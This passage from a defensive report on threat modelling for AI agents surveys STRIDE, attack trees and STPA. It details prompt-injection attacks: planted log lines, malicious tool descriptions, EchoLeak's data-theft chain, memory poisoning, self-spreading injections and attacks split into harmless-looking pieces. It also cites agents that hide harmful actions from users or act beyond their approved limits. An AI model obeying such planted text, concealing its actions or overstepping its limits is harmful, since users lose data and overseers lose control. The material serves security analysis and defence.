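| List | Sorts by | Likely entry for the lockout report |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Kind of harm | Tampering or elevation of privilege, on a broad reading |
| OWASP Top 10 | A mixture of cause, method and result | Agent goal hijack; human-agent trust exploitation |
| MAESTRO | Layer of technology | Goal manipulation, in the agent ecosystem |
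| ATFAA | Aspect of the agent's operation | Hijacked reasoning |
| ASTRIDE | Kind of harm, plus a category for agents | AI agent-specific attack |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attacker's tactic and technique | Prompt injection |

Even the better matches don't quite fit. The report contains an ordinary request for a bad change, with no hidden command or attempt to override the agent's instructions, so a team that looks only for suspicious wording would miss it.

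### How much analysts find

Researchers usually score threat modelling by precision and recall. Precision is the share of reported threats that are correct, and recall is the share of existing threats that the analysts found. A team with high precision and low recall produces a convincing document that misses many threats.

Scandariato and colleagues found this pattern with STRIDE. Over two years they observed 41 master's students, in ten teams, analysing a digital publishing system for newspapers that had no security mechanisms. The researchers compared each team's report with the threats in STRIDE's own catalogue that applied to the system. Average precision was 0.81 and average recall was 0.36. In a third year, four teams with 16 students analysed a version with login and access controls, with an average precision of 0.76 and recall of 0.31.

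Results varied widely around the averages. One team found 53 threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more, and the students seemed unaware of how much they had overlooked. They missed denial-of-service threats most often, apparently because the checklist for that category was so long. The exercise was still useful, because in the third year teams wrote more accurate security requirements after the STRIDE analysis than before it.

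The study was descriptive, with no comparison group, and its participants were students, although they had more training than Microsoft's practitioners typically received. For agents, its measure of recall is a bigger problem. A threat missing from STRIDE's catalogue could not count as overlooked, so a team could have a recall of 1.0 without ever considering prompt injection.

Controlled experiments comparing the two variants of STRIDE bear on the claim that analysing whole interactions would catch more threats. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) randomly assigned 45 students to one of the variants and had them analyse a home monitoring system, mostly in pairs. Precision averaged 0.40 for the per-element variant and 0.43 for the per-interaction variant. The difference was not statistically significant, but the test could not show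 that the variants were equivalent either. One team reported 63 incorrect threats, many of them probably incorrect because the team left out the required descriptions.

Mbaka and Tuma did not measure recall, which would settle the matter. They state that the original experiment, with 110 students, found a significant difference in recall, but *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) reports that the experiment found none. Neither experiment involved an AI system. The case for analysing whole interactions in an agent is reasonable, but it therefore rests on argument rather than experimental evidence.

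### Threat models written by machines

Threat modelling is slow. Scandariato's students found fewer than two correct threats an hour, even without counting the time they spent writing them up. So several groups have tried giving the work to a language model.

ASTRIDE is an automated tool as well as a category list. Bandara and colleagues trained small image-reading models on about 1,200 synthetic examples to recognise threats in diagrams, and had a larger model combine the results. They report training curves and a few sample outputs. In one sample, a model found one threat before training and three afterwards. The curves show signs of overfitting, meaning that a model has learned its training examples better than the general task. Bandara and colleagues set aside a sixth of the examples for testing but give no precision or recall for them, so their claim of accuracy has little support.

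Expert opinion is a better check, though it mainly tests whether the listed threats are sound. In *Auspex* (2025), eight specialists reviewed threat models that an AI tool had produced from system diagrams, and mostly found the scenarios clear and realistic. That is evidence of good precision, but reviewers who see only the listed threats can't easily notice missing ones. *AegisShield* (2025) compares machine-written threats with experts' threats by similarity and readability, so a tool scores well by resembling the expert, even where the expert overlooked something.

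In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) set an easier task, asking eight fairly small open models which STRIDE categories applied to six known threats to 5G phone networks. Across 52 configurations, larger models generally did better, but none was reliable enough for the work, and extra training on security or telecommunications text did not consistently help. Some models invented categories or gave explanations that contradicted their answers. With only six threats and small models, the study is weak evidence of what the leading models of late 2026 can do. It also tested sorting threats rather than finding them, and a model could be good at one and bad at the other.

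A fairer test would use systems whose weaknesses the testers already know. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) proposes this because earlier validation typically treated an expert's threat model as the correct answer. A tester could build a copy of the maintenance agent with ten deliberate design flaws, such as a shared memory that doesn't record who wrote each note, and count how many a person or a model finds from the diagram. The result would still depend on which flaws the tester thought to plant.

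### Threats named and threats tested

Naming a threat takes much less work than testing it, so the lists have grown faster than the evidence. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) compared the lists with the evidence in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*. They compiled 32 families of threat to agents from 66 studies. For each family, they recorded the affected part of the system, the trust boundary involved, the security property that fails and the type of agent system in which researchers had examined it. They then closely examined 22 studies that had carried out attacks and published code, data or other materials.

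Most of those experiments concerned prompt injection, attempts to bypass a model's safety rules, poisoned memory and attacks through tools. Attacks on human oversight, harm that persists across sessions, and failures of shared infrastructure received less attention. Only seven of the 22 experiments tested a defence. Sixteen studied single agents and six studied groups. Baek and colleagues examined 11 benchmarks, ten of which tested only single agents.

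They stress that these gaps describe their sample, which excludes any study without public materials. The benchmarks do not independently confirm the gaps either, since ten of them come from the same studies. But a separate audit also found gaps. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) catalogues 507 types of attack on language models from 932 papers, and finds that six benchmarks contain no test for any of its 27 types of service disruption. Those benchmarks therefore omit denial of service, one of the original categories in STRIDE, the oldest list.

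The number of published experiments on a threat is a poor guide to how likely it is. The break-in at Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents cooperating over several days, and Baek and colleagues' sample includes little on either group behaviour or long time spans. A team that ranked threats by the number of experiments would have put this kind of attack near the bottom.

The existing tests are also hard to compare. Baek and colleagues point out that "attack success" may mean that a model produced a forbidden sentence, that an agent chose a malicious tool, or that something outside the agent actually changed. The benchmark AgentDojo checks whether the attacker's task was achieved, whereas an experiment on intercepted messages between agents counted altered answers to multiple-choice questions. If the maintenance team finds a success rate of 40% in one study and 20% in another, it cannot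 conclude that the first attack is twice as dangerous. For each threat, the team should record what the test counted as success and whether the tested system had tools and permissions similar to the team's own.

Baek and colleagues' four labels also leave out the order of events. They can show that an attack affects memory and crosses the boundary between agents, but not which happened first. The maintenance team needs to know the order to decide where to put its safeguards, because a check on saved notes is useful only if it runs before the next copy reads them.

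## Tracing attack paths and unsafe actions

A team can work out the sequence of an attack by following one piece of hostile text through the agent. Schneider builds his threat models from such walk-throughs. The team picks an entry point, invents a concrete attack that starts there and traces it through his five zones, asking at each step what would stop the attack and what would happen if that safeguard failed.

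The maintenance agent reads logs that strangers attach to bug reports. Suppose an attacker adds a line to a log, disguised as the product's own output, claiming that the error disappears when debug mode is on. Debug mode shows internal data on error pages to help programmers find faults, so customers should never run the product with it on.

| Step | What happens | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
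| Input | The agent opens the log, and the line enters the prompt | Ordinary code that passes on only fixed fields, such as an error code |
| Planning | The agent decides to turn debug mode on | Training may help the model ignore the line, but nothing guarantees it |
| Tools | The agent edits the settings file, and the tests pass | A rule that refuses edits to security settings |
| Memory | The agent saves a note recommending debug mode for this error | A label marking the note as outside text, so that later jobs do not rely on it |
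| Other agents | Another copy reads the note and changes a second product | Separate memory for each product |
| Release | The engineer reads the agent's summary and approves the change | A list of changed settings, produced by ordinary code |

The planning step has no firm safeguard, so the team has to stop the attack before or after it. The team should then try to defeat its own safeguards. Schneider challenges each one by supposing that someone has bypassed it or set it up wrongly, or that the attacker knows about it and adapts. For example, an attacker who learned of the rule about the settings file could plant a line recommending debug mode in the command that starts the product, which a rule covering only the file would miss.

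Walk-throughs are most useful when no single step looks wrong. In one of Schneider's examples, a customer service system has a triage agent that reads customers' requests, a knowledge agent that looks things up and a transaction agent that changes accounts. A customer hides instructions in a request. The triage agent passes them on, the knowledge agent adds genuine information, and the transaction agent makes an unauthorised change because the request came from a trusted peer. Monitoring any one agent would show only normal behaviour. Schneider's remedies include barring the triage agent from instructing the transaction agent directly, and showing the whole chain to a human who must approve sensitive changes.

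### Writing down the attacker's goal

A walk-through runs forwards from an entry point, but a team can also work backwards from what an attacker wants. Schneider warns that a vague goal such as "attacker compromises the agent" leads to an equally vague analysis. He borrows the format that product teams use to describe what customers need: "As a..., I want to..., so that...". For the maintenance agent, the team might write:

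- As the operator of the tool server, I want the agent to send me the repository password, so that I can hide a way into the product.
- As a registered user, I want the agent to remove the limit on wrong passwords, so that I can guess other people's.
- As an attacker who has hijacked one copy of the agent, I want to leave a false note in shared memory, so that the other copies install my package.

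The first part of each story identifies where the attack starts, the second gives the goal to break down, and the third gives the harm, which the team needs for ranking. Schneider combines this format with "persona non grata", a technique Jane Cleland-Huang described in 2014, in which a team profiles an unwanted user as carefully as a real customer. He also profiles every agent this way, as something that may go wrong by itself and as something an attacker may turn against its user. In his experience, teams tend to forget the second possibility.

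If nobody can attach a persona to a story, Schneider considers it "usually not a threat, just a worry". That rule keeps a workshop manageable, but it may lead a team to discard stories about harm that nobody intended.

### Attack trees

Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, explained attack trees using the example of a safe. The goal, opening the safe, is at the top. Below it are four alternatives: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. Any one of them is enough, so they form an OR. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop, but the attacker must be listening and the owner must say the combination aloud, so those two steps form an AND.

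An analyst can then give each step a value, such as its cost, and work upwards. An OR costs as much as its cheapest alternative, and an AND costs the sum of its steps. In Schneier's invented figures, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. Paying that person more might raise the bribe to $80,000, but the cheapest attack would then cost only $60,000, because the attacker could threaten the person instead. Spending more on one safeguard is wasted once another route becomes the cheapest.

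Schneier recommends giving the finished tree to someone else to extend, and repeating this several times over some months if necessary. He concedes that a team may still forget an attack, and nothing in a tree shows that a branch is missing.

### A tree for stolen credentials

Schneider applies the method to a development assistant that can read code, start builds and deploy services. His attacker runs a malicious tool server and wants the developer's credentials in order to release code with a hidden way in under the developer's name. The attacker can place instructions in a tool description, the text that tells the agent what a tool does. Schneider's tree, which he simplified for publication, has this structure:

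- **Goal:** steal the developer's credentials to deploy backdoored code (AND)
  - **Installation:** the developer installs a malicious server that looks harmless
  - **Instructions:** hostile instructions reach the agent (OR)
    - **Hidden text:** a tool description contains them
    - **Later change:** a legitimate tool turns malicious after approval
  - **Access:** the server can reach the stored credentials
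  - **Exit:** the agent can connect to an address that the attacker controls

A minimal set of steps is one that achieves the goal with no step to spare. This tree has two:

1. Installation, hidden text, access and exit.
2. Installation, later change, access and exit.

A single safeguard cuts every path if it blocks a step that both sets contain. Assuming that each safeguard works perfectly, the tree gives these results:

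| Safeguard | Step it blocks | Cuts both paths? |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting servers before installation | Installation | Yes |
| Scanning tool descriptions for instructions | Hidden text | No |
| Pinning, which refuses any tool whose description has changed since approval | Later change | No |
| Keeping credentials out of the server's reach | Access | Yes |
| Allowing connections only to listed addresses | Exit | Yes |

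The tree overstates the effect of vetting because it places tools that turn malicious later beneath an installation that was malicious from the start. Such a tool was legitimate when the developer installed it, so vetting would probably have let it through.

The tree also leaves out some routes. A malicious server that can reach both the credentials and the internet could steal the credentials without involving the agent. An agent with its own access to the credentials could send them out even if the server cannot reach them. Once these routes are added, only the last two safeguards still block every path, and each must cover both the agent and the server. Schneider similarly points out that pinning does not detect a server that keeps its description but changes what the tool does. The tree also has no step for deploying code, which is part of the goal. Credentials that expire within minutes,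 or a review before release, might still stop an attacker who had already stolen something.

### The arithmetic and its main weakness

If the steps are independent, meaning that one happening does not change the chance of another, the probabilities combine as follows:

- **AND:** P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
- **OR:** P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

These invented probabilities for Schneider's original tree cover one developer over one year: 0.2 for installation, 0.3 for hidden text, 0.1 for a later change, 0.5 for access and 0.8 for exit. The chance that instructions reach the agent through hidden text, a later change or both is 1 − (0.7 × 0.9) = 0.37. The chance of the whole attack is 0.2 × 0.37 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.0296, or about 3%.

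Perfect pinning would reduce the chance of a later change to zero and the total to 2.4%. A list of permitted addresses that cut the chance of exit from 0.8 to 0.1 would reduce the total to about 0.4%. The comparison is more reliable than the totals, because dividing the chance of exit by eight divides the total by eight even if the guess for installation was badly wrong.

If a company has 100 developers, each with an independent 2.96% chance of a theft in the year, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − 0.0296)¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. The address list would lower it to about 31%.

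Independence is a poor assumption for agents, because one injected text can cause several steps. Suppose a hostile bug report has to make the maintenance agent install a package, read a password and send it out. Tests show that each step, taken separately, happens for 10% of such reports. Under independence, all three happen for 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of them, or one in a thousand. But an agent that has followed the first instruction may well follow the rest. If the same 10% of reports cause all three steps, the true figure is one in ten, a hundred times higher. The formula that allows for this is:

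P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

To use it, testers must measure how often the second step follows when the first has already happened, or simply test the whole chain.

For alternative routes, assuming independence overstates the risk instead. Three routes with a 10% chance each give a 27% chance that at least one succeeds if they are independent, but only 10% if all of them succeed on the same reports. Because the error can go either way, a team cannot treat the simple formulas as a cautious estimate. The same problem affects safeguards. Schneider wants at least two independent ones for every high-priority step. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their failures are independent, but 10% if they fail on the same wording.

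Drawing the tree differently can also change the calculated probability. If an analyst draws the two minimal sets as separate branches, with probabilities of 2.4% and 0.8%, the OR formula gives about 3.2% instead of 3.0% because it treats their shared steps as separate events.

The bigger difficulty is getting the numbers. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) models the chance that an agent escapes its limits within a given number of retries. None of the 102 published agent safety evaluations it reviewed reported everything needed to estimate the full model. Until testers publish more, a team's figures will often be guesses, and a total such as 2.96% will look far more exact than it is.

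### How well people understand the trees

*Attack-defense trees* extended the notation so that defenses can appear at any level. In the credential tree, the team could add pinning under "later change". Under pinning, it could add the attacker's reply of changing the tool's code but not its description, and under that reply, isolating the server. The tree then records why the team needs both safeguards.

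*Assessing the Understandability and Acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees for Modelling Security Requirements* (Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can follow such diagrams. The 25 participants were students, researchers and professors, most of whom had never studied the notation. After a training video, they averaged about 77% on the test. They scored 91% on questions about concrete trees, such as one for a burglary, and 78% on questions about the bare notation. When they had to extend a tree themselves, they scored 61%, which was not reliably above the researchers' pass mark of 60%.

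Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues (2025) repeated their experiment on paper because some participants had struggled with the online drawing tool. *Evaluating the understandability and user acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees* reports results for 47 people, nearly all computer engineering students. The overall score rose to 83% and the score for extending trees to 75%, though the change of format may not be the only reason.

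Schneider cites this research as evidence that practitioners accept the trees, but the participants came almost entirely from universities. The tasks also told them what to add, so the results do not show whether trees help people find attacks. There is better evidence that non-specialists can use the trees. In *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability*, Schiele and Gadyatskaya (2025) studied 102 people, 49 of whom had a limited background in computer science, and concluded that very little technical background is enough. A manager could probably review the maintenance team's tree, even if an engineer had to draw it.

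### Starting from losses

Some harms involve no attacker, so an attack tree has no attacker's goal to start from. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. When an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting, the agent moves the meeting and sends the colleague concerned an email that discloses the appointment. Nobody wanted the disclosure, and the calendar and email tools both worked as designed.

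System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method that covers such cases. As Leveson explains in the *STPA Handbook*, it assumes that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components even when none of the components has failed. Engineers use it widely in fields such as aviation. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides it into four steps:

1. **Define losses and hazards.** A loss is an outcome that the people concerned find unacceptable, such as injury or a leak of private data. A hazard is a state of the system that would lead to a loss in some worst-case environment, according to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025).
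2. **Draw the control structure.** This diagram shows who or what controls each process, the actions each controller can take and the feedback it receives. A controller may be a person, a program or an agent.
3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** The analyst takes each action and considers when it would lead to a hazard.
4. **Build causal scenarios.** The analyst works out how each unsafe action could come about.

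*Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four kinds of unsafe control action. A controller may fail to give a command needed for safety, give an unsafe command, give a command too early or too late, or stop a command too soon or continue it too long. The paper also says that accidents often happen when a controller has a wrong picture of the process it controls. For an agent, that picture consists largely of the text in its prompt, which an attacker may have written.

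*Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) adapts the method to security as STPA-Sec. STPA-Sec shifts attention from the threat that directly causes a loss to the wider structure that let the system become vulnerable. The first three steps can stay the same, and in the fourth the analyst considers deliberate as well as accidental causes.

### The "deploy" action, worked through

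The maintenance team wants to avoid harm to its customers' data or service. The hazard is that customers are running a version that is insecure or broken. In the control structure, the engineer can approve or reject a change and can stop the agent. The agent can order the release system to deploy an approved change, in stages if necessary. The release system reports its progress to the agent, and customers send in fault reports. The analysis of "deploy" might look like this:

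| Kind of unsafe action | For "deploy" | Possible accident | Possible attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The agent does not deploy an approved fix for a security hole | The release system had wrongly reported that the fix was already live | A stranger's report persuades the agent that the fix is harmful |
| Given when unsafe | The agent deploys code that differs from what the engineer approved | The agent tidied the code after approval | A malicious log leads the agent to add a line after approval |
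| Given too early or too late | The agent deploys code before the database is ready for it | The database update is slower than usual | The tool server falsely answers that the update has finished |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent extends a release to more customers after faults appear | Fault reports wait in a queue that the agent does not read until its next job | An attacker floods the queue so that genuine reports go unseen |

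Each line leads to a requirement. For the second, the release system must reject any code that is not identical to the approved version. That requirement covers both the accident and the attack, so nobody has to decide whether the text was malicious. For the fourth, the release system should pause when the fault rate passes a limit, without waiting for the agent.

The second kind of unsafe action also includes deploying a change that the engineer approved but should have rejected, such as the requested removal of the limit on wrong passwords. The team might respond by requiring a security specialist to review every change to the login code. The method only prompts the analyst to look for such a case, so a tired analyst could still leave it out.

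Building the causal scenarios is the hardest part to do systematically. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal structure for this step because newcomers may get stuck and reviewers need a way to check for gaps.

### What STPA has found in language-model agents

Doshi and colleagues adapted the method to their calendar agent. They listed the people the agent affects, what each of them values and how the agent could cause them to lose it. Two of the resulting requirements can conflict: the agent must promptly tell all the other attendees about a change, but its emails must not reveal private information unless the user authorises it. They turned these requirements into precise rules. No email may contain data that must be kept private from its recipient, and the agent must send one email to each attendee after every calendar change.

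They then built a mathematical model of the agent and its tools in Alloy, a language whose software searches every possible sequence of events up to a set length. Without the rules, the search quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With the rules and the necessary user confirmations, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. This result is strong evidence about the model but weaker evidence about a real calendar, because the rules depend on correct labels for private data and the program to enforce them on a working agent was still only planned.

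*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case closer to the maintenance agent, in which a leading AI developer uses a coding agent on its own software. The paper bases a fictional but typical company on public documents and assumes that it already has monitoring, code review and restricted environments for running code. One unsafe action it identifies is the safety team ordering a shutdown too late, after the agent has produced harmful output.

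A response can come too late even when every component works. The monitoring signal may sit in a queue, or the team may recognise the danger promptly but lose time getting a decision through the company's procedures. Carlucci and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their agent monitoring as taking place after a session ends, so a warning may arrive when the code is already in use. A team that only checked whether a shutdown command existed would miss these delays.

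They also used a second method to look for harm from ordinary variation in how people work. This suggested that a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation alongside the code, as the maintenance company's engineer does, will tend to confirm what the agent meant to do instead of judging the code independently. All of these findings are possibilities derived from documents. Carlucci and colleagues had no operating data to show that any of them occurs, so they declined to rank them.

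Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, reports that STPA can find causes that unstructured analysis may miss. Attack trees are also structured, so this finding is not evidence that STPA would find more than a good attack tree.

### Choosing between the methods

Trees are quicker to draw and make it easy to see which safeguards block every path. They suit the maintenance team's question about the tool server, where it is clear who the attacker is and what they want. But someone has to think of the goal first. Schneider partly makes up for this by treating agents as possible adversaries, but that does not help with the calendar agent, because its email served no hostile goal.

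Real incidents suggest that this gap matters. Bouke examined 22 reports, published between January 2025 and September 2026, of agents acting beyond their approved limits. In 6, the agent could not have completed its task within those limits, and in 13 it carried on instead of stopping. In 20, the agent's environment allowed the forbidden effect. An STPA analyst would come across these problems when considering actions that continue too long and controls that fail to prevent them. The reports cover only incidents that someone chose to publish, so the proportions may not hold for agents in general.

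The main argument against STPA is the amount of work it takes. If the maintenance agent has six important actions, the team must consider 24 kinds of unsafe action, most of them in several contexts and with several possible causes each. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) calls the procedure "systematic, exhaustive, and tedious", and identifies the effort required as the main obstacle to wider use. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different control structures and find different hazards, so even this exhaustive procedure does not guarantee a complete result.

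Language models can do some of this work. Carlucci and colleagues used one to suggest causal scenarios and another to group them, but warn that this may have skewed which scenarios they considered. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* argues that such a tool is itself relevant to safety and needs its own analysis.

ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies recommend STPA and STPA-Sec for agents, but a small team could reasonably start with the actions that are hardest to undo. For the maintenance agent, those are deploying code, installing packages and sending data to the tool server. The team can then draw attack trees for the attacker stories that worry it most, and add any new unsafe actions it finds to the STPA table.

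## Hijacking through content the agent reads

Most of the attack paths that the maintenance team has drawn depend on the agent reading text that a stranger wrote and changing its plan as a result. Greshake and colleagues named this attack indirect prompt injection in 2023. Earlier work had concentrated on direct injection, in which the person typing to the model supplies the hostile text. Greshake and colleagues realised that an attacker with no access to the victim's system could instead leave the text where the model would later look. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat and warned of data theft and of attacks that spread by themselves.

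Attackers now use the method outside laboratories. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

### From planted text to a harmful tool call

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, give an example in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attack has five steps:

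1. **Planting.** The attacker sends the user what looks like a marketing email, with an instruction in its text. The attacker needs only the user's address.
2. **Retrieval.** The agent calls its email tool, and the harness adds the result to the prompt. The attacker's text now sits beside the user's request.
3. **Changed plan.** The model continues from the whole prompt. If the attack works, the plan now includes marking another email, about a critical contract deadline, as read.
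4. **Authorised call.** The agent calls the tool that marks emails as read. The user has given it permission to do so, and the email service complies.
5. **Concealment.** The agent's summary mentions neither the deadline nor the planted instruction. The user sees a normal answer and misses the deadline.

At the fourth step the agent is a confused deputy, so access control does not stop the attack. The fifth step makes the attack hard to discover afterwards. Most users look only at the final answer. Many products show a log of tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

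A parser cannot protect an agent from hijacking by separating instructions from data before the model reads them. Parsers do this in other software by dividing text into parts according to a fixed grammar, but a model receives a single sequence of tokens in ordinary language, which has no grammar that marks a sentence as a command to that particular reader. Whether a sentence is an instruction depends on what the engineer wants, which a parser cannot determine from the sentence. For example, "Run the tests before each release" is an instruction when the engineer types it, but information when it appears in a manual that the agent is summarising. If the engineer asks the agent to follow the manual, the same sentence becomes an instruction again.

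A filter that deleted everything that looks like an instruction would make many agents useless. A good bug report, for example, consists largely of instructions for reproducing the fault. A filter therefore has to estimate which instructions are hostile, and it will sometimes be wrong.

### EchoLeak

The best-known real case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers at Aim Security made public in June 2025. Its entry in the public register of software vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711. In general terms, the chain ran as follows:

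1. An outsider sent an employee an email containing planted text.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot searched the employee's data for relevant material and brought the email into the prompt along with internal documents.
3. The planted text led the model to put confidential details from those documents into a web address in its answer.
4. The employee's software loaded that address automatically, as it would load a picture, and so sent the details to the outsider.

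Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, describes this as data theft with zero user interaction. The employee did have to ask Copilot something, but did not have to open the email or click a link. Microsoft had safeguards at several points in the chain, and the researchers bypassed each one. Microsoft later fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported no sign that anyone had used it against customers.

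Copilot had all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. The data left through the software that displayed the answer, an outward channel that a team could easily omit from a list of the agent's tools. The maintenance team should therefore check what its screens load automatically when the engineer reads the agent's summary.

### Attacks that persist, spread or come in pieces

EchoLeak needed the planted email and the confidential documents to be in the same prompt. An attacker who can get text into the agent's memory doesn't need this, because the text returns in later sessions. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated such an attack on ChatGPT. A malicious web page caused the app to save an instruction in its long-term memory, and the app then sent the user's later conversations to a server he controlled. OpenAI later closed the route used to send out the data.

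For memory poisoning to work, the agent must first write the note and later act on it. The second step may be easier, because the note is in the agent's own style, and Ye and colleagues found that models rely more on a text's style than on its label. Deleting the original email or bug report does not remove the note, so the maintenance team would need a record of which outside text each note came from to clean up.

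An injection can also spread. The planted text has to make the agent repeat it in some output, such as an email or a shared note, and another agent has to read that output. Cohen and colleagues built a self-propagating attack of this kind in 2024, using assistants that read and answer email. Whether such an attack grows depends on a simple product:

new hijackings per hijacked agent = agents that read its output × chance that each of them is hijacked and passes the text on

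If each hijacked agent's messages reach 50 others and 1% of those pass the malicious text on, each hijacking causes half a new one on average, and the attack dies out after about two hijackings. At 3%, the average is 1.5, and the attack keeps growing until it runs out of agents to reach. A modest improvement in resistance can therefore stop an outbreak if it brings that average below one. This is least reassuring for a company that runs many copies of the same agent, because the copies share the same weaknesses.

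An attacker can get past the people and programs that check the agent's work by splitting an attack into harmless-looking pieces. Suppose an attacker sends the maintenance agent three bug reports over a month. In the first, the attacker asks for the time limit on login sessions to come from a settings file. In the second, they ask for a missing setting to mean "no limit", so that older installations keep working. In the third, they ask for the setting to be removed from the standard file because it looks redundant. An engineer could reasonably approve each change, but after the third, customers' sessions never expire. An check that looks at one change at a time would pass all three. A test that logs in, waits and confirms that the session has ended would detect the missing time limit, whoever asked for the changes.

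Most published hijacking rates are for simple attacks. In Dziemian and colleagues' experiments, for example, the attacker controlled one piece of text and the agent had one turn to respond. Those rates give little information about attacks that arrive in pieces or are stored in the agent's memory and take effect later.

### Tests from 2024 to early 2026

Debenedetti and colleagues released the benchmark AgentDojo in 2024. It simulates settings such as an office suite and a bank, and gives the agent 97 ordinary tasks. Each of its 629 security cases pairs one of these tasks with an attacker's task, which the benchmark plants in data that a tool returns. Attacks known at the time succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than a quarter of cases.

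A US government test showed how much an agent's measured resistance to hijacking depends on the attacks used. In January 2025, staff at NIST, in the group now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote new attacks for AgentDojo and tried them on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack had succeeded against the same agent in 11% of cases, and the strongest new one succeeded in 81%.

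*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 leading models. They caused over 62,000 violations of the agents' rules. Direct attacks had an average success rate of 5.7% and indirect ones 27.1%. For attacks aimed at a forbidden action, such as an unauthorised purchase, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. The organisers later replayed a selection of the successful attacks, and with ten tries the success rate approached 100% for most models.

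The defences did no better than the models against determined attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), by researchers from several AI laboratories and universities, describes adaptive attacks on twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although the developers of most had reported success rates close to zero. Those developers had mostly tested against a fixed set of known attacks, so their low figures showed little beyond the defence's ability to stop those attacks. The researchers also ran a human competition on AgentDojo tasks, with ten models and five defences, and paid $200 for the shortest working attack on each challenge.

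The 2026 competition is the most informative of these tests because Dziemian and colleagues also required concealment. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, gave a final answer that did not reveal it. Ordinary code usually checked the action, and a language model scored the answer. The organisers were the security company Gray Swan AI, several leading AI laboratories, and the British and US government AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

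Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was 4.82% for agents that call tools, 3.13% for agents that operate a computer through its screen, and 2.51% for coding agents. More capable models were not reliably safer. Scores on a hard science test correlated only weakly with hijacking rates, and the correlation was not statistically significant. A model's family, and presumably how its developer had trained it, mattered more.

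The most successful strategy was to imitate the model's own reasoning, which fits what Ye and colleagues found about style. But Dziemian and colleagues switched off the reasoning feature in most of the models, so the strategy may work less well when that feature is on.

The researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, whereas none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. A single participant wrote 63 near-identical attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on one company's model and use it on another's, particularly if the first model is hard to attack.

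### Rates for the models of late 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports two tests of the model that lead to different conclusions. The first is a benchmark that Gray Swan built from its competitions, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks chosen because they had worked on many models. The second uses Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. Shade made 200 attempts in each scenario. Anthropic ran the Shade test with and without its "probes", which check tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them.

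| Test | Attempts | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, no probes | 1 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, no probes | 10 | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, no probes | 15 | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Shade, coding, no probes: successful attempts | 200 per scenario | 9.26% | 2.68% |
| Shade, coding, no probes: scenarios breached at least once | 200 per scenario | 31 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
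| Shade, coding, with probes: successful attempts | 200 per scenario | 2.05% | 0.39% |
| Shade, coding, with probes: scenarios breached at least once | 200 per scenario | 18 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

(The Shade figures for Opus 5 are for the model with its reasoning switched on, as it always is in Fable 5.1.)

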